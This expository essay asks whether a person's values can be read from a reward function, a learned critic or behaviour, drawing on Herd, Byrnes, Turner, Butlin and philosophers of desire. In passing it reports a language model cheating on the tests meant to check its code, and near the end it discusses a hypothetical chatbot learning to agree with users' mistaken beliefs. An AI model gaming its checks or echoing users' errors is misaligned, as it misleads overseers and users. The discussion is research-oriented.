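# Whether a person's values can be read from a reward model or from learned behaviour

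## The parts of a learning agent and the question of where values are stored

In reinforcement learning, an animal or program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a reward signal that marks how good or bad the result was, and adjusts its behaviour. Computer scientists took many of the core methods from studies of animal conditioning, and neuroscientists have since found activity in mammalian brains that closely resembles the quantities in those methods. If people learn in roughly this way, a person's values, meaning what that person cares about, should have left a trace somewhere in the learning system, though it is much less obvious where.

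Seth Herd, who builds computational models of the brain, proposed in the post *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) that human preferences may largely be the output of the critic, a learned component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. A commenter asked whether a person's reward circuitry, if separated from the rest of the brain, would contain what an observer needs to learn that person's values. The commenter thought not, arguing that reward circuitry would respond strongly to heroin, while the information that the person does not want heroin is stored in the actor, the component that holds learned tendencies to act. Herd replied that both the actor and the critic would contain such information, though not to the same degree, since the critic probably updates faster. Comparing these answers requires distinguishing the parts more clearly than the term "reward circuitry" does.

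### A child and a hot stove

A two-year-old who has never encountered a hot stove crosses the kitchen, sees a glowing burner, puts her palm on it and burns herself. Five parts of a learning agent have a role in what happens.

Her innate reward function is the unlearned mapping from stimuli and bodily states to reward signals. Since birth, it has assigned a strongly negative reward to heat damage in the skin, but it has no entry for stoves. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system separate from the visual cortex, as a source of information for the part of the brain that generates reward.

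The reward signal is the output of this function at each moment, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. It might be −10 at the instant of contact and 0 for most of the afternoon. A complete recording of the signal would show when the child got hurt. The function is a lasting fact about her, so someone who had it could work out what would hurt her, including things that have never happened to her.

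The critic is her learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation. Textbooks also call it the value function, which is confusing here because "value" in that phrase means expected reward, which may or may not have anything to do with what she cares about. Before the accident, her critic contained no information about stoves. Afterwards, it gives a low estimate for standing within reach of a glowing burner.

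Her policy is her learned tendency to take each action in each situation, and the actor is the part that holds it. She used to be likely to reach for bright objects, but now she is unlikely to reach for this one. A policy is enough to produce behaviour, without any reasons, because it maps situations to probabilities of action. For example, an adult who last touched a hot burner thirty years ago still keeps her hand away from hot burners.

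The last part is the world model, which is her beliefs about how things behave: the glow means heat, the knob turns it off, and the metal stays hot for a while afterwards. These beliefs don't include any judgment of what is good or bad. Many reinforcement learning programs have no world model, but a person clearly does.

### The prediction error and the two things it trains

Reward does not train the critic and the policy directly. What trains them is the prediction error, written δ (delta):

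δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the child's situation, s′ is her situation a moment later, and r is the reward signal she received in between. V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates for the two situations. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. At 0.9, a reward one step later counts nine-tenths as much. V(s) is meant to approximate the discounted sum of all future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. If the estimates are accurate, V(s) equals r + γV(s′) on average, so the prediction error δ averages out to zero. A positive δ means things went better than the critic's estimate implied, and a negative δ means they went worse.

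The same number then drives two updates.

Critic: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Policy: θ ← θ + βδ ∇ ln π(a|s, θ)

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right", and α and β are small positive learning rates. In the second line, a is the action she took, and π(a|s, θ) is the probability that her policy chooses it in situation s. θ is the set of adjustable quantities that determine those probabilities, which in a brain would be the strengths of connections between neurons. ∇ ln π(a|s, θ) is the direction in which changing θ raises the log-probability of the action fastest. So a positive prediction error makes the action she just took more likely next time, a negative one makes it less likely, and larger errors cause larger changes.

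In an invented example, every estimate starts at zero, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The child stands at the stove and touches it, so r = −10. The next situation (hand pulled back, crying) has an estimate of 0, so δ = −10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −10. The critic's estimate for standing at the stove falls to −5, and touching becomes less likely.

The next day she walks from the middle of the kitchen up to the stove and touches nothing. Nothing hurts, so r = 0. But she has moved from a situation with an estimate of 0 to one with an estimate of −5, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5. The estimate for the middle of the kitchen drops to −2.25, and walking up to the stove becomes less likely too. Everything she learned on the second day came from the critic's earlier estimate, with no contribution from the innate reward function.

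Animal psychologists called this effect higher-order conditioning long before anyone wrote the equation. In an experiment that Pavlov described, an assistant taught a dog to salivate at the sound of a metronome that preceded food. The assistant then showed the dog a black square just before the metronome, with no food, and within ten trials the dog was salivating at the square.

The critic and the policy store different information, although the same number trains both. The critic stores a magnitude, so one can tell from it that the stove is worse than a cold bath. The policy stores only how likely she is to take each available action, relative to the others, in a given place. Neither stores the cause, so an estimate of −5 could have come from a burn or from a parent's shout.

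### Imagining an outcome before acting

The child sometimes thinks ahead instead of acting from a trained tendency. At four, she wants the biscuit tin on the shelf behind the stove, which she has never reached for before. Her world model predicts that her arm would pass over the burner, her critic's estimate for that imagined situation is low, and she goes to find an adult. This is model-based evaluation, which means judging an action by imagining and evaluating its outcome instead of using a stored estimate or habit. Herd emphasizes this in his exchange with the commenter. He says that when people act from habit, the critic may play no part until the action is over, if at all, but that when they think ahead, it estimates how good the predicted outcome is and in that sense controls the decision. The decision also depends on what the child believes. If she did not know that a glowing burner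 is hot, the critic's low estimate for burns would not affect her choice.

Steven Byrnes, who writes on brain-like AI, points out in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that an agent of this kind cannot query its own reward function about arbitrary hypothetical situations. It can only observe the function's outputs and learn to predict them. When the child imagines touching the burner, no burn signal arrives, so she relies on a learned prediction, which may be wrong. Byrnes gives the example of a person who expects not to enjoy a film the second time and then likes it even better. People can evidently be mistaken about their own innate reward functions, which is one reason to doubt that asking them would settle what those functions contain.

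Byrnes also thinks that the line between innate and learned is less clear in a brain than in a textbook. Suppose someone short of salt thinks of eating a salty cracker. A learned assessment predicts that the plan will lead to salt, the brainstem combines that prediction with direct information about the body's salt level, and the thought alone produces a positive reward signal. The reward signal then depends partly on learning, even if the rule for combining the two inputs is innate.

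According to Herd, extensive experimental work supports matching the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain) to the actor and the dopamine system to the critic. The standard demonstration uses a hungry mouse and a red light that comes on exactly three seconds before a food pellet. As the mouse learns, dopamine release shifts from the pellet to the light, as the equation predicts for a reward that is no longer a surprise. If food follows the light only half the time, roughly half the dopamine is released at each. Herd acknowledges that most of this evidence concerns short, simple predictions in animals, and that applying it to human preferences about things like freedom is extrapolation.

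Byrnes, in a discussion under *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, calls the human brain "some yet-to-be-invented variation" on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The person he was answering expected something messier, because evolution had plenty of time to complicate both the wiring and the learning rules. The single number r is certainly a simplification. Animals use different brain mechanisms to pursue good things and to avoid bad ones, and the two systems have different properties, so the scheme may be weakest for the kind of learning in the stove example. Still, for the question about values, only a modest part of the scheme needs to be true, namely that something unlearned generates reward and that experience builds several distinct things on top of it.

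### Three things that go by the name "reward model"

Much of the confusion about where values are stored comes from the phrase "reward model", which people use for at least three different objects. We can distinguish them by asking whether a child's aversion to hot stoves is in the reward model.

If the phrase means her innate reward function, the answer is no. That function covers burns, but the accident didn't change it, and it would be the same if she had grown up in a house without a kitchen. An observer who could read it perfectly would learn a lot about human beings but little about her in particular.

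If it means her critic, the answer is yes from the moment of the burn, because the aversion is stored there as a low estimate for glowing burners. The estimate does not show whether being near a burner is bad in itself or bad because of what tends to follow. On the second day of the example, the middle of the kitchen also acquired a negative estimate, though nobody would say that she cares about avoiding the middle of kitchens.

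Engineers mostly use "reward model" to mean a network fitted to human judgements, which they use to score an AI system's outputs. This network is not part of anyone's brain. Its score for advice to touch a hot burner depends on which examples the judges saw and what they believed about stoves, so the score could be low even if none of the judges had ever burnt a finger. The network also usually pools many people's judgements, so an aversion in it would not belong to any particular person.

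Byrnes uses the phrase in yet another sense, to mean the agent's learned prediction of the reward on one particular step, whereas the critic estimates all the reward still to come. He wants both because, if the critic's estimate suddenly drops partway through an imagined sequence of events, the agent needs some way to tell whether a reward was due at that step or whether its estimates are inconsistent.

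The exchange under Herd's post has the same problem. The commenter treats "reward circuitry" and "the critic" as the same thing, while Herd uses "the critic" to mean something shaped by a lifetime of experience. A flat "no" is easy to accept about the innate reward function but much more open to dispute about the critic, so Herd and the commenter probably disagreed more in wording than in substance.

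### Two engineering methods that depend on the answer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour, which is the output of its policy. Because people make mistakes, users of IRL often assume that a person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the person chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their estimated value, so better actions are more likely but not certain. For example, if a record shows that a four-year-old never comes within a metre of the stove, but contains no burn, IRL has to find a reward function that explains why she avoids it.

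Trained reward models are instead based on people's judgements. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers ask people which of two outputs they prefer, train a network to give the preferred output a higher score, and then use reinforcement learning to train an AI system to produce outputs that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, traces it to several previously separate fields and notes that combining them relies on varied assumptions about human nature. One such assumption is that a judgement expresses reward. The network's score takes the place of r in the equation above, but a person comparing two outputs draws on learned estimates and beliefs about consequences, and cannot consult an innate reward function.

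In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she prefers the taste of ice cream but eats vegetables for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. In the second case, health is a terminal goal, something she wants for itself, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, something she wants because it leads to health. Marklund and colleagues argue that common methods of learning reward from choices fail to separate the two kinds of goal, because they tend to assign high reward to situations from which a person expects good things later, even when those situations offer nothing good in themselves. The result is closer to Alice's critic than to the reward function the engineers set out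 to estimate.

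## What the innate reward signal contains and what it leaves out

The heroin example from the discussion under *Human preferences as RL critic values* is an argument that nobody could work out a person's values from the reward system alone. In full, it goes like this:

1. If a certain person took heroin, their reward system would respond very strongly.
2. This person does not want heroin. They don't seek it out, and it has no place in their plans.
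3. An observer who could examine only the reward system would therefore credit them with a preference they do not have.
4. So the information that they don't want heroin must be somewhere else. The commenter puts it in the actor and describes it as a consequence of the person's history.

The person in the argument has never taken heroin, so the drug has never trained anything in them. The commenter describes their avoidance of it as learned behaviour that "happens to generalize in a way that contradicts what the critic would do" if they tried the drug. If the person instead became an addict and started to value heroin, the commenter attributes this change to the actor too. The same innate reward function is compatible with both wanting and not wanting heroin, so the difference cannot be in that function.

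Herd's main reply is that someone who turns heroin down is predicting the life that would follow, "stealing and scrounging through filth for another fix" like the characters in *Trainspotting*, and that the critic gives that life a very low value. The critic also predicts that the drug will feel wonderful, and the decision rests on that prediction if the person never thinks of the consequences. Otherwise it rests on a rough sum in which withdrawal and degradation count heavily against the high. Herd accepts that the actor controls much of what people do, but because the critic trained the actor, he still regards the critic as in charge, "minus generalization errors".

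Separating the innate reward function from the critic resolves much of this dispute. In the earlier example of the person who has never used heroin, the innate reward function would return a large positive number when the drug took effect, as most people's would, but it has no entry for syringes, dealers or debt. Their critic has learned about heroin only second-hand, from warnings, films and perhaps an acquaintance's decline, and it assigns a low value to a life of using it. Their policy keeps them away from the drug, and their world model includes the belief that withdrawal follows use. The commenter is right that the innate function does not contain the refusal, and Herd does not claim otherwise.

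The commenter and Herd still disagree about whether the refusal is learned only in the actor, as the commenter thinks, or in both the actor and the critic, as Herd thinks. If someone lost their trained habits but kept their critic and world model, Herd's view implies that they could imagine a life on heroin and still judge it bad, while the commenter's view implies that the refusal would be gone. Experiments with drugs that affect the actor and the critic differently could help settle this.

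Herd and the commenter also disagree, less explicitly, about the gap between what a person avoids now and how highly the critic would rate it after a first dose. Herd's wording implies that this gap is an error of generalization, while the commenter thinks the avoidance is simply what the person values. It is hard to see how an experiment could settle this, since both accept the same facts about the brain and differ over which of them to call a preference.

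### What is on the list

The commenter also doubts that people value everything in the reward function. No newborn animal has an accurate estimate of long-run reward, and a single reward for a complicated adult behaviour would be useless to an animal that never produced the behaviour by chance. Innate rewards therefore have to work as a curriculum, with small rewards for each step in roughly the right direction. The commenter calls them a breadcrumb trail and says they have "a sort of planned obsolescence". Suppose babies receive a little reward whenever their own hand moves into view, which would help them learn to reach. The reward function would then include a reward for seeing one's own hand, though hardly any adult cares about that.

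This curriculum exists before any learning, so it must belong to the innate reward function rather than the critic, where the commenter places it. Herd agrees with the substance and thinks a small variety of innate reward signals provides the early nudges, which the critic then extends as it connects those rewards to other things.

Researchers don't know how many innate rewards there are. Food and injury are easy cases, but curiosity and social approval are less clear. Herd reports that he looked for hard evidence that these two are innate rewards rather than learned ones, and found none. In one experiment he cites, monkeys released dopamine when they were about to get information about an upcoming water reward, even though the information could not change the amount of water or the odds of getting it. This shows that information can act as a reward, but the monkeys could have learned to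 treat it as one.

Another commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* thought it plausible that social motives are innate. This commenter cited the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that motives to share and be with others drive most open-ended human behaviour, and pointed to strong differences between humans and chimpanzees. Herd thinks an innate reward for approval is probably real. But he notes that approval tends to come with food, water and shelter, so a child might learn to value it as Pavlov's dog learned to respond to the black square.

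The second commenter worried that a critic able to attach high estimates to anything could generate its own reward from pleasant thoughts, leaving the person no reason to do anything else. Herd answers that innate rewards keep correcting the critic throughout life. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat is very hungry by evening, and the hunger signals to the critic that something in the afternoon's plan was wrong. Similarly, he says, someone who loses months and a job to arguing about freedom on the internet might then lower their estimate of the arguing, or even of the ideas. If he is right, the innate reward function limits which learned values can survive, even when it includes none of them.

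### Two people with the same reward function

The heroin argument is one case of a more general relation. Write R for the innate reward function and H for a person's history, meaning everything they have done and experienced. Write L for the learning process, including its learning rates and the way it generalizes. If values come from learning, then

values = L(R, H)

Someone who knows R and L but not H can work out what the person would come to care about given different histories, but can't tell which of these outcomes describes the actual person.

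Two hypothetical sisters, Ines and Marta, have identical reward functions. Stroking a warm, friendly animal gives a reward of +2 and a bite gives −10, but there is no entry for dogs as such. The learning rule is the one from the stove example, with α = 0.5, every estimate starting at zero, and nothing further happening after each meeting. Ines strokes the neighbour's dog three times, and her critic's estimate for meeting a dog rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Marta's first dog bites her, and her estimate falls to −5. Twenty years later, Ines keeps two dogs and Marta crosses the road to avoid dogs. An observer with only a perfect copy of the reward function would have the same information about both women.

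How much this matters depends on how much L(R, H) varies across the lives people actually lead. Nearly every childhood includes hunger, minor burns and some company, so nearly everyone ends up wanting food and avoiding burns. An observer could infer these values without knowing a person's history and rarely be wrong. A person's attachment to a particular friend is at the other extreme, because no innate reward function could specify that friend.

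A person's history includes what they were thinking as well as what happened to them. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions that past rewards created and particular contexts activate. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who proposed the theory, call these influences shards. When a friend smiles, the resulting reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Two people could therefore receive the same reward and develop somewhat different values if one had been thinking about the joke and the other about the friend.

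The strength of the brain's response also depends on past rewards. Herd notes that if an animal has received at most four food pellets in an experiment, getting four produces a large dopamine response. If it has recently received ten, four pellets produce only about four-tenths of that response. He concludes that people do not maximize any single quantity. But dopamine tracks prediction error, so the response could change even if the innate function did not. A recording of reward-related activity would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing what the person was used to.

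### Whether reward is something the learner wants

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it is usually a mistake to read a reward function as a statement of what the agent is trying to get. In the stove example, for instance, reward enters the policy update only through the prediction error δ. The update changes how likely an action is, but it does not require the policy to represent reward or aim at it.

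In Turner's example, you eat pizza with friends, and the taste triggers a reward. Your brain then works out which earlier thoughts and decisions led to the reward, a process called credit assignment, and makes them more likely in future. Those thoughts were probably about your friends or the pizza shop being nearby, so the reward strengthens those. If you had been thinking "eating this will activate my reward circuitry", the reward would have strengthened that thought instead, and you would have come to care a little more about reward for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the pizza to pizza without the reward.

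He predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to care primarily about their reward signal. He also concludes that reward does not express how good an outcome is, because its function is to shape the agent's thinking. On this view, the −10 for a burn measures how strongly the burn affects learning, which need not match how much the child cares about burns. De Font Reaulx instead treats reward signals as information about what is valuable to the agent, not as what makes it valuable.

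Turner argues that real learners don't meet the conditions of the theorems that seem to contradict him, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon die. Under those conditions, reinforcement learning provably arrives at the policy that collects the most reward. One such method, value iteration, keeps a value estimate for every possible situation and repeatedly passes high estimates back to the situations that lead there. If you learned this way and cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the estimates for situations on the way to it would eventually rise, all the way back to your home, and you would set off to get it. A real person who never tries a drug never receives the prediction error that would train them to want it, which explains how someone can refuse heroin for life.

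Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness. Turner uses this example to answer the common objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward during training. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as it favours seeking reward.

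In a note added in September 2023, Turner restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy directly from reward without using a model of what actions lead to. This seriously limits how far the argument applies to people, because people plan. An agent that imagines several outcomes and picks the one with the highest predicted reward is choosing on the basis of reward, however it came to do so. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize expected reward, but he doubts that we can learn much from AIXI about systems that anyone will build.

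The objection has less force against a planner whose predictions are rough, because it compares outcomes using learned estimates attached to things like dogs and friends. If Ines imagines wireheading, which means spending her life with an electrode stimulating her reward system, she may mostly notice that nobody is feeding the dogs. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for this kind of reason. The post *What’s the Relationship Between “Human Values” and the Brain’s Reward System?* gives a similar explanation, in which a far stronger source of reward would displace the strategies that make up a person's present values, and the strategies that have lasted are the ones that steer away from such sources. But this protection weakens as a planner predicts its own reward more accurately, unless its decisions also depend on something other than predicted reward.

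Model-free training alone doesn't determine whether a network will keep a habit or adapt when the rewards change. If a simple network has learned to choose the left lever for a reward, and the experimenter moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly undoes the habit. But a network with a memory of its recent rewards, trained by the same model-free method on many such swaps, can learn to switch levers after a few failures without further training. It can do this even though the training method contains no model of the world and no planning.

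Turner himself thinks that most people, offered a choice between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. He also accepts that some people care strongly about reward itself. Olli Järviniemi, who praised the essay in a review, later clarified that he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely in AI systems. He cited the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on the tests meant to check its code. He still endorses the more modest claim that learners are not reward-seekers by definition, so anyone who says a learner seeks reward must give an argument. Even how strongly a person wants reward itself may therefore depend on their history, and an observer could not read it from R.

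### The case for the reward function

Some philosophers nevertheless give reward a central place in what people value. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin considers the proposal that AI systems should learn what individual people value and take their objectives from that. He points out that people treat things as valuable in many ways, including choosing them, desiring them, judging them to be good, and having brain processes that assign values to actions and outcomes. People also have reward functions, and Butlin asks whether these would be a suitable target for AI systems to learn.

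Butlin defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat stimuli as having certain values for the purpose of learning. He needs the word "innate" because learned estimates also influence later learning, as the second day at the stove showed. Stimuli with positive values include food, sex and some social interactions, and those with negative values include injury and illness. The reward function leaves out ice cream, books, sports and specific friendships, because people have to learn to value them. Butlin says the reward function describes a person's "most fundamental values", in the sense that the person learns all their other values from it and would have learned different ones in other circumstances.

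This view agrees with the formula L(R, H) but emphasizes R. R is fundamental in a causal sense, since Marta would not fear dogs if bites did not hurt. But her fear also depends on the bite having happened, and she may care a great deal about things far from the start of the causal chain.

Butlin judges whether a set of values is a good target by asking whether a life that scored highly by those values would be good for the person living it. A life high in reward would have plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also have good relationships, if high social reward requires real friends and family. It would be most likely to lack knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities. Butlin thinks reward may cover some of these too, because psychologists have argued that people are intrinsically motivated to learn, explore and play, and some theorists explain this motivation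 by proposing that progress in learning is itself a reward. His optimism therefore depends partly on innate rewards for curiosity and company, for which Herd could not find hard evidence.

Butlin then gives three reasons for pessimism. One is that the boundary between the agent and its environment is unclear. In the standard theory, reward comes from outside the agent, but an animal has to infer how rewarding its situation is from what it perceives and generate the signal internally. The computer scientist Andrew Barto concludes that the "agent" of the theory is a sort of homunculus inside the mind. If that is right, direct brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life.

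Heroin raises the same difficulty. If the reward function covers things in the world, such as food and injury, it does not include heroin, which merely produces the signal without the things that normally cause it. If the function instead covers anything that raises the signal, it assigns heroin one of the highest rewards. The commenter's opening premise is plainly true of the signal, but it is true of the function only under the second definition.

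Butlin is also unsure how reward relates to pleasure. If they are the same, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, including one spent in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies convincing simulated experiences. Many philosophers think such a life would not be good. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several, a very pleasant life need not be highly rewarding.

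Butlin's last reason is that people may not have a reward function in the required sense. Psychologists widely accept that humans learn values through more than one system, and if those systems use different reward functions, there is no single function to find. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of human choice. That would be the most damaging result, because it would undermine L(R, H) as well as the proposal he is assessing.

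Butlin's test also concerns what is good for a person, which can differ from what the person cares about. A parent who would give up food, comfort and company for a child's sake has values that conflict with their own high-reward life, even if that life would be good for them. So the reward function could pass the test and still be a poor record of the parent's values.

### Desire as a state of the reward system

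In *Desire*, the philosopher Timothy Schroeder (2006) distinguishes three main accounts of what a desire essentially is: something that leads to action, something that involves pleasure, or something that opens a person to reward-based learning. He defends the learning account.

Action-based theories of desire are the most widely held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a version in which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango is disposed to go to the fridge or the shop, even if she is too tired to go now. In reinforcement learning terms, this places desires in the policy and the world model together. The commenter who attributed the refusal of heroin to the actor took a similar view.

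The usual objection to action-based theories of desire is that people can be disposed to do things they don't want to do. A nervous tennis player who believes a certain way of serving will cause a double fault may become more likely to serve that way. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recalls Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for doing it. The man has the disposition but doesn't seem to want the radios on. Another objection is that no action could satisfy some desires, such as wishing never to have been born. Defenders can reply that these are wishes and not desires.

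Schroeder argues from neuroscience that a single structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, is the common cause of the actions, feelings and patterns of attention that we associate with desire. Since that system outputs a learning signal, he concludes that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In the version he developed with Nomy Arpaly, to desire something intrinsically, or at least partly for itself, is to constitute it as a reward. Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer, who takes a correct step back and sees his partner smile. If the smile makes his brain release a positive learning signal, then he wanted the smile, plausibly because it means approval, which he wants for itself.

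The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this theory, a creature could desire sunny days without feeling anything about the weather or being inclined to do anything about it, as long as it could represent sunny days and learn from them in the right way. Critics find this hard to accept. Schroeder can reply that scientists sometimes discover that a familiar thing has an unexpected nature, and that the link between desire and action may be very reliable without being part of what desire is.

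Even if Schroeder is right, his theory does not support reading values from the innate reward function, because people have many intrinsic desires that they were not born with. The encyclopedia's example is Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win for its own sake. If this means that his brain treats their wins as rewards, it did not do so when he was born. The set of rewards in Schroeder's sense grows with experience, while the function R in the equations stays fixed, so someone who could read only R would not find Ben's desire.

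Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but argues that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong state. The system computes both the reward being received now and the reward expected next. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the received reward, while Pober identifies it with the expected reward. On Arpaly and Schroeder's reading of the evidence, an addict's brain persistently over-predicts how rewarding the drug will be. They think the fault is in this prediction and not in what the addict intrinsically desires, so they conclude that addicts are less responsible for taking the drug. Pober cannot excuse addicts on that ground because he treats the prediction as the desire. He acknowledges that Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, whose findings he relies on, interpret the brain mechanisms differently.

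Pober gives an example very close to the heroin case. Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and she loves them. If desiring something means that one's reward system would treat it as a reward on receipt, then Marge seems to have wanted frog legs all along, even while the thought disgusted her. The same reasoning might seem to imply that people who have never touched heroin want it. Schroeder can avoid this conclusion about heroin because he requires a representation of the desired thing to drive the learning, whereas heroin acts on the reward system chemically. But that reply doesn't apply to Marge, who tasted the frog legs in the ordinary way. If desire depends on expected reward, as Pober proposes, she began to want them only when her brain came to expect something good from them, an expectation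 that the critic learns.

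## What the learned value estimate contains

If Pober is right that to want something is to expect reward from it, the critic is an obvious place to look for a person's values. This fits Herd's proposal in *Human preferences as RL critic values*. He says people differ from current programs mainly because they attach estimates of future reward to better and more abstract concepts.

The critic avoids the main weakness of the innate reward function. A lifetime of reward has trained it, so its contents would differ between Ines, who keeps dogs, and Marta, who crosses the road to avoid them. It can also estimate the value of anything a person can think about. In the strongest version of Herd's hypothesis, when someone says they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers dopamine release. The neuroscientist Read Montague defended the same theory in a popular book, in which he called it a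 human superpower to be able to treat almost anything as a source of reward.

People choosing a career can't imagine every consequence, so they look a few steps ahead and judge the position they would be in, as a chess player does. Herd thinks the critic also supplies this judgement in planning. Anyone who could read the critic would know which imagined futures attract the person.

Such a critic might reward a person just for thinking about freedom. Herd's answer rests partly on the correcting effect of innate rewards. He also suggests that a critic could learn to discount freedom that one is only imagining, much as rodents can learn that a red light predicts food except when a blue light comes on with it. A commenter asked what signal would serve as the blue light. Herd offers two speculative candidates: brain activity specific to planning without acting, and the weakness of imagined events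 compared with real ones.

Byrnes reaches a similar view in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* by dividing a learning agent into a planner that starts with no desires and a "little demon" that has access to the reward signal and edits the planner's desires to match it. If the planner assigns 10 points of desire to an event that brings −5 points of reward, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses rules of thumb, such as adjusting the desire for whatever the planner was thinking about when the surprise came. In the terms used so far, the desires are mainly the critic's estimates, and the demon is the learning process driven by the prediction error.

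The planner uses these desires because it has no access to the reward function. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes, like Herd, says that a person refuses an addictive drug because the critic's estimate of its value is low. He adds that some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the high, and describes this as editing the reward function to match the critic.

In this case the critic seems to be a better record of what the person cares about than the reward function. But Byrnes counts anything that tips a decision as a desire, including the urge to smoke another cigarette or keep replaying a song. The critic would contain high estimates for these too, and the estimates alone wouldn't show which desires the person approves of.

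### The estimate depends on current habits

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, define the value of an action as the total reward to expect from taking it and then following the current policy in every later choice. For a situation s and a policy π, the corresponding estimate is

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s, π]

where E means the average over everything that might happen. A different policy can give a different number even if every reward stays the same.

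Suppose a long walk gives Ines a reward of 8 and an afternoon on her phone gives her 1. If she walks on three out of four free Saturdays, the correct value estimate for a free Saturday is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.25. If she then gets out of the habit and walks on only one in ten, the correct estimate falls to 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7, even though the reward for a walk is still 8.

The change also affects the value of decisions that lead to free Saturdays. If swapping a shift to get one has a reward of −2, the swap was worth −2 + 0.9 × 6.25 ≈ 3.6 in the first year and −2 + 0.9 × 1.7 ≈ −0.5 in the second. Someone reading her critic might conclude that she had stopped caring about time off, when she had only changed how she spent it. The critic was accurate in both years, so further training would not remove the problem. Because value estimates depend on behaviour, a danger that a person reliably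 avoids can even disappear from them.

Some learning methods instead estimate the reward available under the best policy, which would not change with Ines's habits. Fox and Loewenstein include the difference between learning about one's current policy and learning about another one among the topics worth studying in animals.

### Ends and means receive the same kind of estimate

The stove example showed that the critic's estimate does not distinguish ends from means, and Herd accepts this. For a programmer, writing one function is a subgoal toward a working program, and Herd thinks the critic may rate it on the same continuum as freedom. The brain may work this way, but such a rating doesn't help us learn what the programmer cares about.

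In principle, the critic and the world model together contain enough information to separate ends from means. An observer could rearrange the equation that accurate estimates satisfy on average:

r = V(s) − γV(s′)

Suppose Alice eats vegetables for her health, and her critic assigns a value of 9 to eating vegetables and 10 to the good health that follows. With γ = 0.9, the reward for eating vegetables is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so eating them is purely a means. If the value of eating them were still 9 but she expected nothing good to follow, V(s′) would be 0 and the reward would be 9, so eating them would be an end.

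This calculation can go badly wrong while someone is still learning. After the second day in the stove example, the child's estimates were −2.25 for the middle of the kitchen and −5 for standing at the stove. For the walk from the middle of the kitchen to the stove, the equation gives −2.25 − 0.9 × (−5) = +2.25. An observer would conclude that she likes the middle of the kitchen for its own sake, although the true reward there was 0. Byrnes's agents include a separate prediction of immediate reward. If brains have one too, and an observer could find it, the subtraction would be unnecessary.

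In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada instead holds that the reward function determines what an agent seeks for its own sake, while value estimates predict how to get it. He gives the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan first becomes attached to the team through innate rewards for spending time with Dad and friends, and for displays of athleticism. The team then becomes a source of reward signals itself. As with Ben's attachment to his ice hockey team, the innate reward function does not contain this acquired reward, and the critic contains it only mixed with the rewards expected later.

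### Situations outside past experience

Training keeps the critic close to the reward function only in situations like those it was trained on. *What Values May an AI Learn?* explains why with an imagined chatbot whose critic learns from human feedback. Honest answers usually get good ratings, so the critic might learn to favour text that matches what the chatbot's world model represents as true. But agreement with the user's beliefs would predict the ratings better, because users also reward mistakes they share, and this pattern is about as simple to learn. The two patterns agree whenever the user is right, so a test on questions the user understands perfectly would not distinguish them.

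The post presents this as a simplified thought experiment. Its critic is trained from scratch, whereas current language models are first trained on human text. The post also warns that the critic might learn only a "messy kludge of patterns" that happens to predict reward, rather than a clean concept.

In people, the order of learning matters too. Byrnes points out that a child learns early that eating candy predicts certain rewards. Years later, the same person learns that certain brain signals predict those rewards equally well. By then the person already expects the rewards, so the prediction error is near zero and they develop little desire for the brain signals. They still want candy, but might have wanted something else if they had learned these things in a different order.

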